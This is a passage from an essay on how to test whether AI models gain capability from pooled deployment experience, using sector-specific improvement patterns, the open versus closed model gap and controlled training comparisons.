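Continued improvement in a model whose base stayed the same would be more informative. Outside testers could give the model comparable unpublished tasks every week. If its scores rose steadily between major releases, a new base model couldn't be the reason. The provider would still have to disclose how it trained the updates, since it might have used simulated tasks instead of customers' work.

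Testers could also look at where the improvements occur. Suppose a provider begins to serve pharmacies, and its model soon gets better at pharmacy work but not at similar work in veterinary clinics, where it has no customers. That would point to experience as the cause, because improvements from training in simulations would be unlikely to match the provider's customer list so closely. If so, improvements should also come later in jobs where outcomes take longer to appear.

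Tests such as EBR-bench can show whether individual models learn from repeated attempts, a precondition for much of what Patel expects. By July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that models did. Stronger evidence of such learning would still not show that copies were sharing what they learned.

If experience became the main source of progress, the gap between closed and open-weight models should widen, especially in jobs that are hard to simulate. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so its developer sees only part of the work it does. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. If the gap widened in every field at once, the cause could instead be that closed developers had more chips. Large discounts for customers who let providers train on their usage would also suggest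 that providers considered that experience valuable.

A provider could measure the effect of pooled experience by training two versions of the same base model with the same amount of compute, one on the fleet's records and the other on tasks prepared in advance, and then testing both on work from new customers. If the version trained on the fleet's records did better, and its advantage grew each year, pooled experience would account for a growing share of the model's progress.
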